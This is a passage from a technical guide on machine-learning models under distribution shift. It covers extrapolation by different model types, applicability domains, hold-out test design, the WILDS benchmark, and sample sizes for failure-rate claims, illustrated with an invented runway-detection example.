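Choosing the worst factor gave inconsistent results. On one task it gave 73.3% with 20 extra demonstrations but only 62.5% with 100. A low score shows where the model fails, but not whether more data will fix it. For example, the runway model may do worst in fog so thick that extra images barely help, while a few dusk flights would help more. The curves address this problem but require repeated training and testing. Zha and colleagues also report gains on real robots, but they tested each model only about 15 times, so one success changes the result by nearly 7 points.

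If the team has a large archive of unlabelled images, it can use the model to choose which ones people should label, a method called active learning. One version selects the images on which the model is least certain, and another selects a varied set that represents the whole archive. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tested both for finding defects in images. When 5% of the images in the archive had defects, both versions nearly tripled a score that penalises missed defects and false alarms, compared with random selection of the same number of images. They found about three-quarters of the defects after people had labelled 20% of the archive, whereas random selection would be expected to find about 20%.

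The advantage almost disappeared when defects made up 95% or more of the archive. A third selection method did worse than random selection unless defects were rare, and none of the methods protected against a change in the defect rate once the model was in use. Active learning also cannot select fog images that nobody has taken. Images the model is uncertain about may be unreadable rather than informative, so the team should look at a sample before paying to label the rest.

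A simulator can produce the missing condition at any airport, with exact labels. Chigot and colleagues tested this for night landings. They combined 1,000 real daylight images from 19 airports with 10,000 simulated images from 199 airports, half of them at night. The test used real images from eight other airports, and they scored the detectors by average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training images | Day | Night |
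|---|---|---|
| Real, daylight only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The simulated images nearly tripled the night score, but it remained more than 23 points below the day score. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the night images, because the simulated set also included many more airports. The night score of a model trained with simulated daylight images alone would have separated the two effects, but Chigot and colleagues report only that model's daytime score.

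Simulated images also have features specific to their source. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator worked well on X-Plane images but poorly on the others. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. However, the combined training set included images from every source in the test and was much larger than any single-source set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of variety. All the test images were also simulated.

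Images from a generative model carry a further risk because the model can repeat errors in the data it learned from. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses repeated training on a model's own output. Keeping the data from earlier rounds limits the error when each round adds the same amount of data, but if each round adds more than the last, the error eventually rises anyway. A simulator at least includes knowledge from outside the data set, such as the layout of runway lights and how fog scatters light. The runway team would need to keep some of its 40 real flights to test whether the simulated fog is realistic enough.

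## Predicting what the model will do beyond its data

Collecting more data rarely fills every gap, so engineers also need to predict how a model will behave where it has no training data. Models that agree closely within the training range can make very different predictions outside it, largely because each kind of model extends patterns differently.

### How models continue a curve

A neural network consists of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add a constant and apply a simple function to the result. One common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With one input, a ReLU unit's graph is two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, so the graph of a network of these units is a chain of straight pieces.

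Training moves the breakpoints to regions where the data are curved. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks with 12 ReLU units to x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 cut the error in that range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the breakpoints were better placed. There are no examples beyond 3, so another bend there would not reduce the loss, and the last linear piece continues indefinitely.

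If the last piece follows the tangent at x = 3, where the curve's height is 9 and its slope is 6, the network predicts 9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9. This gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², the square of the distance past the edge of the training data.

A decision tree divides the inputs at thresholds and predicts the average training answer in each part. Beyond the last threshold, its prediction stays constant. The table compares several models of x² fitted between −3 and 3:

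| Model | x = 6 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 36 | 100 |
| ReLU network that follows the tangent | 27 | 51 |
| Decision tree | at most 9 | at most 9 |
| Single straight line | 3 | 3 |
| Quadratic formula | 36 | 100 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it can't predict a value above the highest one in its training data either. If all its training sales were below £800,000, it will never value a house at £1 million.

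Networks with other activation functions behave differently beyond their data. Sigmoid units level off, and in Rocha and colleagues' test the sigmoid network flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single GELU unit, common in language models, is flat on one side and rises on the other. A network of them usually rises on both sides because some units rise to the left and others to the right. At x = 200, the GELU network predicted about 1,100, while the correct value was 40,000.

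A straight continuation is correct if the true function is also straight beyond the data. A ReLU network can learn the absolute value function, |x|, from a range that includes the corner at zero and extrapolate it with almost no error. It would fail on a sawtooth with 50 teeth if the training data covered only three.

Networks that take images as input often behave differently. Rocha and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. They limit their own account to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers. The invented runway model might therefore place the corners in a night image near their average position in the training data, an error that would be harder to notice than corners far outside the picture. Classifiers can also become more confident far from their data, because the scores for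 each class keep growing along the last piece.

### Features as assumptions about the world

Training data often can't determine which continuation beyond their range is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares a sine wave with a ninth-degree polynomial. Between −π and π, the two typically differ by about 0.2% of the wave's size. Farther out, the polynomial grows without limit while the wave keeps repeating.

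A network trained on the sine wave had an error of 0.3% inside its training range and 156% between π and 3π. With sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the same network had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These features take the same values at x = 1 and x = 1 + 2π, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation in the features. This is an easy case because one of the features, sin x, is the function being predicted. Choosing the wrong features can also lead to large errors. Measured against the polynomial instead of the sine wave, the same predictions had an error of 99.8%.

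Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on choosing between two such formulas. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between them over the training inputs, σ the size of the random noise and n the number of records. For at least one of the formulas, any method that uses only these data will identify it, when it is the true one, with probability no higher than

Φ(ε√n / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.071, σ = 0.5 and 20 records, the limit is 62%. With 200 records it is 84%. Choosing features by their score on random held-out records was unreliable even in a test with very little noise, where it found the right ones in 244 of 300 trials, while scoring them just past the edge of the range found them every time.

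Scientific knowledge can supply the missing assumption. In one experiment, models were trained to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 planets close to their stars, then tested on 481 planets farther out. A neural network given the orbit's size and the star's mass had an error of 7% on orbits in the training range and 79% on larger ones. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of those two inputs. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of about 4% in both groups. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 61% on the larger orbits, so the right inputs are not enough unless the model also extrapolates correctly from them.

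In images, the useful assumption is often that some difference doesn't matter. Laboratories dye tissue samples before photographing them, and the colours vary between hospitals. Stain normalisation estimates how much of each dye a sample contains, then redraws the image in standard dye colours. Aguilar and colleagues tested it on a tumour detector trained with images from three hospitals:

| Treatment of the images | Accuracy, familiar hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital |
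|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 68.2% |
| Stain normalisation | 97.6% | 94.1% |
| Same mean and spread for each colour in every image | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| Random colour changes during training | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| One fixed colour change for all images | 98.4% | 57.7% |

An engineer who compared only the scores at familiar hospitals would choose to leave the images unchanged, which gave the second-worst result at the new one. Standardising the colours of each image worked as well as the detailed model of the dyes (third row), so the detailed model was unnecessary. There was only one new hospital, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. Standardising colour would be harmful in a task where overall colour is a sign of disease.

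A partly correct assumption can be worse than none. In a simulated problem with repeating inputs, features whose frequency was 10% too low gave a slightly smaller error than features with the exact frequency inside the training range, but an error about 30 times larger outside it. In a related problem with four interacting inputs, applying the right transformation to only some of them gave an error of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the training range, while applying it to none gave 0.35.

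Correct features also need enough data. In their coverage experiment, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the exact features for a repeating function whose inputs all interact, then varied the number of records. They measured R² outside the training range, where a negative score is worse than predicting the average:

| Inputs | Records | R² outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.66 |
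| 4 | 625 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 729 | −0.79 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.99 |

Good performance required about 5ⁿ records for n inputs, or 625 for four inputs and 15,625 for six. Scores were almost identical inside and outside the range, so the poor results came from sparse data rather than extrapolation. Fewer records were needed when fewer inputs interacted. With four inputs, at most three of which interacted, 256 records gave an R² of 0.99.

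### Combinations missing from the data

Predictions for a new combination of familiar conditions also depend on an assumption about how the conditions' effects combine. The invented runway model is right on 99% of dry daylight images and 90% of dry dusk images. Suppose it is right on 97% of rainy daylight images and has no data for rain at dusk. Two rules fit these figures exactly but give different predictions for rain at dusk. If the losses add, dusk lowers accuracy by 9 points and rain by 2, so accuracy is 88%. If the error rates multiply, dusk raises the error rate tenfold and rain threefold, so the error rate is 30% and accuracy is 70%.

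*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* gives conditions under which data on single drugs, for example, determine the effect of a combination. Its model can include an interaction that adds random variation to a weighted sum of the doses, then uses a curve to convert the total into part of the outcome. The outcome must either always rise or always fall as the variation increases. Under this condition, the spread of outcomes for one drug reveals parts of the curve that only combinations would otherwise reach. Data on single drugs can't confirm that combinations follow this model, and the paper's neural-network version doesn't enforce all of the model's conditions.

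### Error bounds

The best-known bound for a classifier on new data comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010. For yes-or-no questions it is

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ.

The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of the kind under consideration, between how often the two models disagree on the training distribution and how often they disagree in use. The last term, λ, is the smallest error, summed over the two distributions, that any single model of that kind could have.

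Suppose the invented first stage, which decides whether a runway is in view, is as accurate in daylight and at dusk as the runway model, and the share of dusk images again rises from 10% to 50%. A flexible class of networks could include two that agree on every daylight image and disagree on every dusk image, which would make ½d equal to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Adding the 1.9% error on the training distribution would give a bound of 41.9% plus λ, while the expected error calculated earlier is only 5.5%.

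If every new image was taken at night and no training image was, ½d can be 1, which pushes the bound above 100%. Engineers also can't calculate λ without correct answers for data from the new conditions, and with those they could measure the model's error directly. The bound helps explain what can go wrong, but engineers can rarely use it to show that a model is good enough.

Similar bounds for numerical predictions add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and more training data doesn't reduce this penalty. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) obtains a stronger result by assuming that the target function is holomorphic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around each point, including points in a surrounding region of complex numbers. The size of that region limits how far a model can extrapolate.

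With one input and training data between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree n can predict as far as ±ω with an error of roughly

n(ζ/ρ)ⁿ, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1),

and ρ measures the size of the region. For 1/(x + 3), which is infinite at x = −3, ρ can be almost 5.83. At ω = 2, ζ is 3.73, so apart from the factor n, the error shrinks by about a third with each extra degree. But noise in the data can grow by a factor of up to nζⁿ, which is about 5 million at degree 10.

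Adcock and colleagues prove that this instability can be avoided for a function of many inputs if the function is increasingly smooth in the later inputs. The error then keeps falling with more data, whatever the distribution of new inputs, as long as they lie within a larger box of suitably limited size. In their experiments, more data also made ordinary networks more accurate outside the training range. For a model of a piston with seven inputs, four times as much data cut the error by about 46% inside the training range and 25% over a range 1.4 times as wide.

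This is compatible with the failure on x². At x = 4.2, which is 1.4 times the training range, the tangent gives 16.2 instead of 17.64, an error of 8%. At x = 10 the error is 49%. Short extrapolations can be accurate enough even when the model continues the wrong curve.

The proof covers specially constructed models that are generally impractical to fit and whose design depends on how far the new inputs extend. It also requires a smoothness condition that has to be justified by knowledge of the problem, such as the equations of a physical process. The condition excludes |x|, which a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly, and there is no reason to expect a runway detector to meet it.

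### Does distance from the data predict failure?

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied networks whose training data they knew completely. Each network received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write the arithmetic formula that produced them. The researchers listed about 7 million formulas with up to six operations and made two maps of them, one arranged by the formulas' written structure and the other by the shape of their graphs. On each map, they trained a network on formulas from the central 80% and tested it on the outer 20%.

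The network's first attempt was correct 13.1% of the time on both familiar and new graph shapes. Success fell from 18.8% on familiar structures to 13.0% on new ones, and larger networks still did worse on new structures. New structures may be harder than new shapes because the network receives the shape as input but has to generate the structure itself.

The choice of training formulas also affected how many problems the networks solved. Networks trained on formulas that varied in both structure and shape solved about 19% of problems in each of three test sets. Those trained on formulas chosen only for variety in shape solved 30.5% of the matching test set but only about 10% of the other two. When the test set differed from the training set, the problems a network solved were on average closer to a training formula than those it failed. For the network with the most varied training data,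 tested on similarly varied problems, distance made almost no difference. Distance from the training data is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Applicability domains

Chemists use this idea to decide when to trust models that predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from numerical descriptions of its structure. The applicability domain is the region in which they consider the predictions reliable. Guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, requires a defined domain before regulators use such a model. There are four common ways to draw the boundary:

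- A value box accepts an input if every feature is within its training range. It is easy to explain but includes combinations that never occurred.

- Leverage measures how far an input is from the centre of the data, allowing for the spread of the features and the correlations between them.

- Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an input is from the most similar training records.

- Density methods estimate how common similar inputs are and reject those in sparse regions.

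For a straight-line model with one feature, leverage is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the n training values xᵢ. A common cut-off is three times the average leverage, or 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients. Suppose 100 invented runway images are spread evenly between 1 and 3 nautical miles. The cut-off is 3 × 2/100 = 0.06, which accepts distances up to about 3.3 miles.

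If half the images were at 1 mile and half at 3, an image at 2 miles would have the lowest possible leverage despite being a mile from any training image. Nearest-neighbour distance would reveal this gap, but it depends on the scale of each feature. Recording the images' distances in metres instead of miles would make that feature outweigh all the others. Density is hard to estimate when there are many features and few records.

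A simple way to set a nearest-neighbour cut-off is to measure the distance from each training record to its closest neighbour, then accept new inputs whose distance to the nearest training record is within the 95th percentile of those distances. For the runway images, the neighbour should come from a different flight, because near-identical frames from the same flight would make the typical distance tiny and the system would reject almost every new approach. The 95th percentile is a convention and doesn't show where accuracy becomes too low.

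A better cut-off uses test images with known answers. Suppose the invented runway team sorts them by distance from the training data:

| Distance to the nearest training image | Share of test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 1 to 2 | 15% | 96% |
| 2 to 3 | 4% | 88% |
| More than 3 | 1% | 60% |

If the model must be at least 95% accurate in every row that the system accepts, the cut-off is 2. Overall accuracy without a cut-off is 97.7%, so if only the average had to reach 95%, the system could accept every image. The cut-off rejects 5% of images, and the model would have been right on about 82% of those, which matters if the system rejects inputs during flight. With 2,000 test images, the last row contains only 20, so the margin of error on its accuracy is about ±21 percentage points. The team should check the cut-off on images they didn't use to choose it.

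A boundary around the training data can detect only differences in the features used to define it. In Aguilar and colleagues' tissue experiment, only 29% of images from the new hospital had average colours inside the region that contained 95% of the training images. After stain normalisation, the share of new images inside the region rose to 95%. A check on colour alone would still miss an unfamiliar type of tumour. No check on inputs can detect conditional shift if the inputs look the same as before.

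Distance-based methods can also overestimate uncertainty, because a model that has learned the correct rule can be right far from its data, as linear regression was for the distant planets. Rocha and colleagues describe a test in which the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant questions, yet distance-based methods rated those questions the most uncertain.

### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

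Another possible boundary is the convex hull of the training data, described earlier. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull, even if it comes from the same distribution as the training data.

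The number of records needed for their convex hull to enclose new points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the hull starts to contain most new points at about 2^(d/2)/d records, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Images have far more dimensions, because each pixel counts as at least one. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the related point that checking the hull is useless when the features outnumber the records.

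Balestriero and colleagues also tested the 512-dimensional features inside a trained image network. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of new ImageNet photographs fell inside the training hull. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1%. Since such networks classify many new photographs correctly, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even without a distribution shift.

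In reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues that a network may still interpolate in a space with fewer dimensions, which its internal features represent only indirectly. For example, each point on a circle lies outside the convex hull of the others, because straight lines between them pass through the circle's interior. But if we describe each point by its angle, a new point lies between two known neighbours. However, nobody can check the claim for a real network without first finding the right low-dimensional description.

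*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent. How far an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data may therefore be more informative than whether it lies outside.

The two sides mostly disagree about how to describe the input. In the hypothetical runway example, a new daylight image and a night image would both lie outside the convex hull of the model's training pixels, so the hull can't distinguish a routine input from an unfamiliar one. The conditions listed in the operational design domain can be used to distinguish them, because the training data include daylight but not night.

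## Testing performance under shift before deployment

Before deploying a model, engineers can hold out data from some of the conditions that the training data lack and test the model on them. What a good score means depends on which data they hold out.

### Five ways to choose a test set

The choices below run roughly from easiest to hardest, with the invented runway model as the example:

| Test set | Runway example | What a good score supports |
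|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random tenth of the approaches | The model works on more data from the same source |
| Held-out group or site | Every approach at five of the airports | It works at other airports like those five |
| Later time | Approaches from the year after the training data | It copes with a year's change, if future changes are similar |
| Held-out value range | Images from beyond 2 nautical miles, after training on nearer ones | The training method can extrapolate about that far in that direction |
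| Independently collected data | Approaches that another operator flew, photographed and labelled | It works despite differences in equipment and labelling that the first team didn't plan for |

A random split often ranks models correctly for new data but can't show whether any of them performs well enough on that data. The order in the table is approximate. For example, a new airport with a standard runway may be easier than a foggy week at a familiar one.

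In the first four tests, the team trains a model without the held-out data. It usually then trains the final model on all the data, so the score measures the training method rather than the final model. Independently collected data can test the final model, and some assurance programmes also require these data to be independent of the vendor. Any test set stops being a fair test once the team has used its scores to choose between models. A team that wants to tune its model for new airports therefore needs one group of unfamiliar airports for tuning and another for the final test.

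### Holding out the top of a range

*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) tests methods that attach an uncertainty interval to each prediction. It compares random splits with range hold-outs on eight public data sets.

They first checked how much extrapolation the random splits involved. They reduced each data set's inputs to the directions that contain 99% of the variance, then counted the test points inside the convex hull of the training data. Between 46.0% and 99.6% of the test points in each data set were inside. This share also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the ship engine data, it was 99.6% in the reduced space but only 1.3% with all 14 features.

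To force extrapolation, they took one feature at a time, held out the roughly 10% of rows with its highest values, and retrained every method on the rest. They did this for 61 features, with three random divisions of the remaining rows into training and validation data, which makes 183 conditions. The intervals became less reliable on all eight data sets for every method that relies on a single model. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value for four of the methods, after the researchers had rescaled the intervals on data from inside the range:

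| Data set | Random-split test points inside the hull | Intervals that contained the true value, held-out range |
|---|---|---|
| Building energy | 82.3% | 12% to 62% |
| Ship engines | 99.6% | 29% to 69% |
| Yacht resistance | 83.2% | 68% to 71% |
| Concrete strength | 63.5% | 77% to 90% |
| Robot arm | 51.5% | 87% to 90% |
| Protein structure | 98.0% | 89% to 93% |
| Power plant output | 97.4% | 90% to 94% |
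| Wine quality | 46.0% | 90% to 94% |

The share of random-split points inside the hull does not predict how reliable the intervals are beyond the range. The wine data have the lowest share but some of the best intervals. The intervals failed most often on the three data sets where the basic network was most accurate on random splits, so a team could be most overconfident in its best model. This is probably because an accurate model gets narrow intervals, and even a modest extrapolation error puts the true value outside them. The wine model was already so inaccurate that its intervals were wide enough to cover the extra error.

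Combining ten independently trained models helped in at least one case. Yadav and colleagues had the resources to test this on only 24 of the 183 conditions. For the conditions among those 24 that came from the ship-engine data, 91% of the intervals contained the true value.

The invented runway team could use the same design by training on images from 1 to 2 nautical miles and testing on images from 2 to 3. The result would be weak evidence of performance at 4 miles, or closer than 1. The team could also hold out a band in the middle, such as 1.8 to 2.2 miles, because a point inside the hull can still be in an isolated region. *Towards certification* (2024) points out that good interpolation isn't assured in such regions.

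A hold-out tests only the stage of development from which the team withheld the data. Yadav and colleagues also ran a "held-out season" test on a weather model, leaving summer or winter out of the year of data used to set the width of the intervals. The model itself had trained on every season from 1979 to 2015. The test therefore shows whether intervals set using data from other seasons still work in winter, but not whether a model trained without winter data can forecast winter weather.

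### Hold-outs that mostly test interpolation

A test group can resemble the training data even when its category was left out of training. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined this with more than 700 tests, most of them on predicting a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. In each test, they trained models without one group of materials, such as all those containing magnesium, and tested them on that group.

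Most of these tests were easy. With one element at a time left out of a large database, a neural network had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%. The inputs describe each element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so the models could treat a missing element as lying between its neighbours.

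Li and colleagues checked which tests required extrapolation by drawing a two-dimensional map of the materials from the model's internal features and measuring how densely the training data covered each test material's position. When the model was trained on simpler materials and tested on those with five or more elements, 92% of the test materials were in regions that the training data covered well, and the model's error on them was lower than on a random split. Other researchers had presented success on this kind of test as a new ability of large models.

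The test that left out oxygen was much harder. About 87% of the oxygen-containing materials were outside the covered regions, and on those the model did little better than predicting the average. Hydrogen and fluorine were also difficult. A random forest was one of the weaker methods on random splits but came first or second on all three elements, so a random split would have been a poor basis for choosing a model here.

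The two kinds of test also lead to opposite conclusions about collecting more data. In the easy test, on materials with five or more elements, the error kept falling as the training set grew. In the hydrogen test on the largest database, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to 1 million materials made the error five times as large, because the model increasingly overestimated the energies. A team that ran only the easy test would conclude that it should collect more of the same data.

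The map is imperfect because it reduces many features to two dimensions, the researchers chose the density cut-off themselves, and some materials in dense regions still had large errors. It is still a useful check before a team describes a test as out-of-distribution. For the invented runway model, holding out an airport whose runway, surroundings and weather resemble those of the training airports would test little more than a random split of flights.

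### WILDS and the new-hospital test

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known benchmark for testing models under realistic shifts. It consists of ten data sets in which each record is labelled with its source, such as a hospital, a wildlife camera or a country. Some data sets test the model on new sources, while others use sources that also occur in training and score the model on the group where it does worst. A satellite-image data set combines the two. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is for the region of the world where the model does worst.

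In Camelyon17, one of the ten datasets, the task is to predict whether a small square of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The training images come from three hospitals, the tuning images from a fourth and the final test images from a fifth. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the fifth.

The gap of 22.9 percentage points is evidence of a problem, but its size is uncertain. According to Miller and colleagues, the test images from familiar hospitals come from the same 30 tissue slides as the training images, which probably raises the score on those hospitals. The 85,054 test images from the new hospital come from only ten slides. Across training runs with different random starts, the score at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. In a recent rerun, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction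 Powered Inference* (2026) reports 96.6% on familiar hospitals, 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another. A team that tested at only one new hospital could have estimated a loss of about 18 points or about 29, depending on which hospital it used.

A gap can also arise because the new data are harder for any model. For example, Koh and colleagues note that heads of wheat are harder to detect where farmers plant more densely. They recommend training a second model on a mixture that includes data from the new source, then comparing both models on the same test images. If the invented runway model does badly at a mountain airport but a model trained partly on images from that airport does well, the team needs more varied data. If both do badly, more images may not help, and the team may have to improve the camera or exclude the airport from the ODD.

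Three training methods designed for shifts generally failed to beat ordinary training when the benchmark appeared. Results on Camelyon17 have since improved greatly. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, which collects published scores, lists several methods from 2024 that score between 92.1% and 95.4% at the new hospital, so its images are not much harder in themselves. One of these methods changes the training images to imitate expected differences between hospitals. However, researchers have worked with the same ten slides for years, so some of the gain may come from choices that suit this hospital. Ordinary training from scratch still had the original problem in the 2026 rerun.

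The benchmark is still in use. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) tests a new method on Camelyon17 and the wildlife camera images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose image model scores poorly on the wildlife and satellite data, but much better after further training.

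WILDS can't be used to estimate how often shifts harm performance, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in performance. They examined several real shifts that caused no large drop, including changes of location in object recognition for driving, and left them out.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the invented runway model fails on 1% of approaches. The probability of no failures in n independent approaches is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If the model has no failures in 299 approaches, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 5% with the same confidence, the team needs only 59 approaches without a failure.

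The claim applies to the mix of conditions in the test. To make it separately for each of the 54 combinations in the runway ODD, the team needs 54 × 299 = 16,146 approaches. Each claim would still have a 5% risk of error, so if all 54 combinations had a failure rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed by luck. To limit that chance to 5%, the team needs 695 approaches per combination, or 37,530 in total.

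A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 approaches without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The team can allow one failure if it plans for 473 approaches, or two if it plans for 628, but it must choose how many failures to allow before the test starts. Adding approaches after a failure until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

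These numbers assume independent cases, but images from the same slide are not independent. If errors on the same Camelyon17 slide had a correlation of just 0.01, the 85,054 test images would estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 990 independent images. All the images come from one hospital, so they count as a single case for a claim about new hospitals.

The same applies to airports. Suppose the invented model meets its requirement at all ten airports in a random sample of unfamiliar ones. The team can then claim with 95% confidence only that the model would fail at fewer than 26% of such airports, no matter how many flights it made at each. To support a claim about new places, it is usually better to spend the budget on testing at more places than on more flights at each one.

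### Testing fewer cases

Most teams cannot fly 16,146 test approaches. They can reduce the number needed in several ways, but each weakens the claim the tests can support or adds an assumption.

Risk-weighted testing sets stricter limits where failures would be frequent or dangerous. Suppose the hypothetical team keeps the 1% limit for ten common combinations and four rare but dangerous ones, and accepts a 5% limit for the other 40. The total falls to 14 × 299 + 40 × 59 = 6,546. The team has to justify the looser limit by how rare those conditions are and what a failure would cause, and the calculation changes if the aircraft moves to a route where they are common.

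Pooling treats several combinations as one. If the runway's surface makes no difference, the 54 combinations become 27 and the total falls to 8,073 approaches. But if half of each group's approaches were on asphalt and none failed, those 150 or so approaches alone would support only a failure-rate limit of about 2%. The 1% claim for asphalt therefore depends on both surfaces having the same failure rate. Pooling light and dark conditions would be much harder to defend.

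Testers can also test only some of the combinations. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing them with the combinatorial method described earlier. Nine of the 54 runway combinations include every pair of conditions, so 9 × 299 = 2,691 approaches would test all the pairs. The other 45 combinations would go untested, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only in fog, at night and on concrete together, unless one of the nine happened to include all three.

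Labels can also be a large part of the cost. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two kinds of test that don't need the correct answer. Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If the invented team mirrors an image from left to right, the predicted corners should move to the mirrored positions. In differential testing, testers run several models on the same input and investigate disagreements. Both can find faults cheaply, but a model can pass them and still be wrong, for example by marking a road as the runway in both the original image and its mirror image.

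Simulation is the easiest way to produce rare conditions. If night fog occurs on 2% of approaches, the team would need about 15,000 ordinary flights to encounter it 299 times, whereas a simulator can generate 299 examples in a day. But the limit calculated from these examples applies only to simulated approaches. A model trained on images from the same simulator may also perform better on simulated approaches than on real ones.

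The team can check the simulator by recreating real flights in it. Suppose the model failed on six of 300 real approaches, and only two of those failures recurred in the simulator. A clean record on simulated flights would then be weak evidence that the model will succeed on real ones. Six failures are too few to measure the simulator's miss rate precisely, but enough to show that it can't replace real tests. The simulator is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, because the team can confirm a suspected failure with a few real flights.

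Testers can also keep the real inputs and simulate only the answers. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took real inputs from 13 public data sets and generated the answers from functions they chose. Because they knew which functions remained plausible given the training data, they could calculate how uncertain a model should be in regions with few records. This can't be calculated from real answers alone. The results depend on the chosen functions, so they repeated the tests with three different families of functions.

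### Reporting results by condition

A model with high average accuracy can still fail on a particular group of examples. On the WILDS data set of online comments, the standard model classified 92.2% of comments correctly as toxic or non-toxic. Koh and colleagues also measured its accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight demographic groups, and the lowest was 56.0%. A training method that prioritizes the worst-performing group of comments raised the lowest accuracy to 70.0%.

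Suppose the invented runway team adds night and fog images to its training data, then tests the new model on 2,000 independent approaches. The requirement is 95%. The table gives a 95% Wilson interval for each condition, which works better for small samples than the simple ± margin used earlier:

| Condition | Approaches | Runway found | Accuracy | 95% interval | At least 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
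| Day or dusk, clear | 1,400 | 1,386 | 99.0% | 98.3% to 99.4% | Yes |
| Day or dusk, rain | 340 | 333 | 97.9% | 95.8% to 99.0% | Yes |
| Day or dusk, fog | 60 | 57 | 95.0% | 86.3% to 98.3% | Undecided |
| Night, clear or rain | 160 | 154 | 96.3% | 92.1% to 98.3% | Undecided |
| Night, fog | 40 | 24 | 60.0% | 44.6% to 73.7% | No |
| All approaches | 2,000 | 1,954 | 97.7% | 96.9% to 98.3% | Yes |

The model passes the overall test easily, although it misses the runway on 40% of approaches in night fog. Those approaches make up only 2% of the test, so the misses lower the average by less than one point. The 40 night-fog approaches are too few to measure accuracy in that condition precisely, but more than enough to show that it is below 95%.

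Both undecided conditions reached the required score, so a table without intervals would show them as passes. If accuracy at night in clear weather or rain stayed at 96.3%, the team would need about 1,200 approaches instead of 160 to bring the lower end of the interval above 95%. The team should choose the table's rows before seeing the results, because a search through many groups will usually find one that looks bad by chance, and any group found that way needs a fresh test.

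With results broken down by condition, another operator can also reweight them for a different route, as in the earlier calculation for dusk. If 20% of approaches on that route were in night fog and the other conditions kept their relative proportions, expected accuracy would be 90.8%, below the requirement.

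## Judging models whose training data are vast or undisclosed

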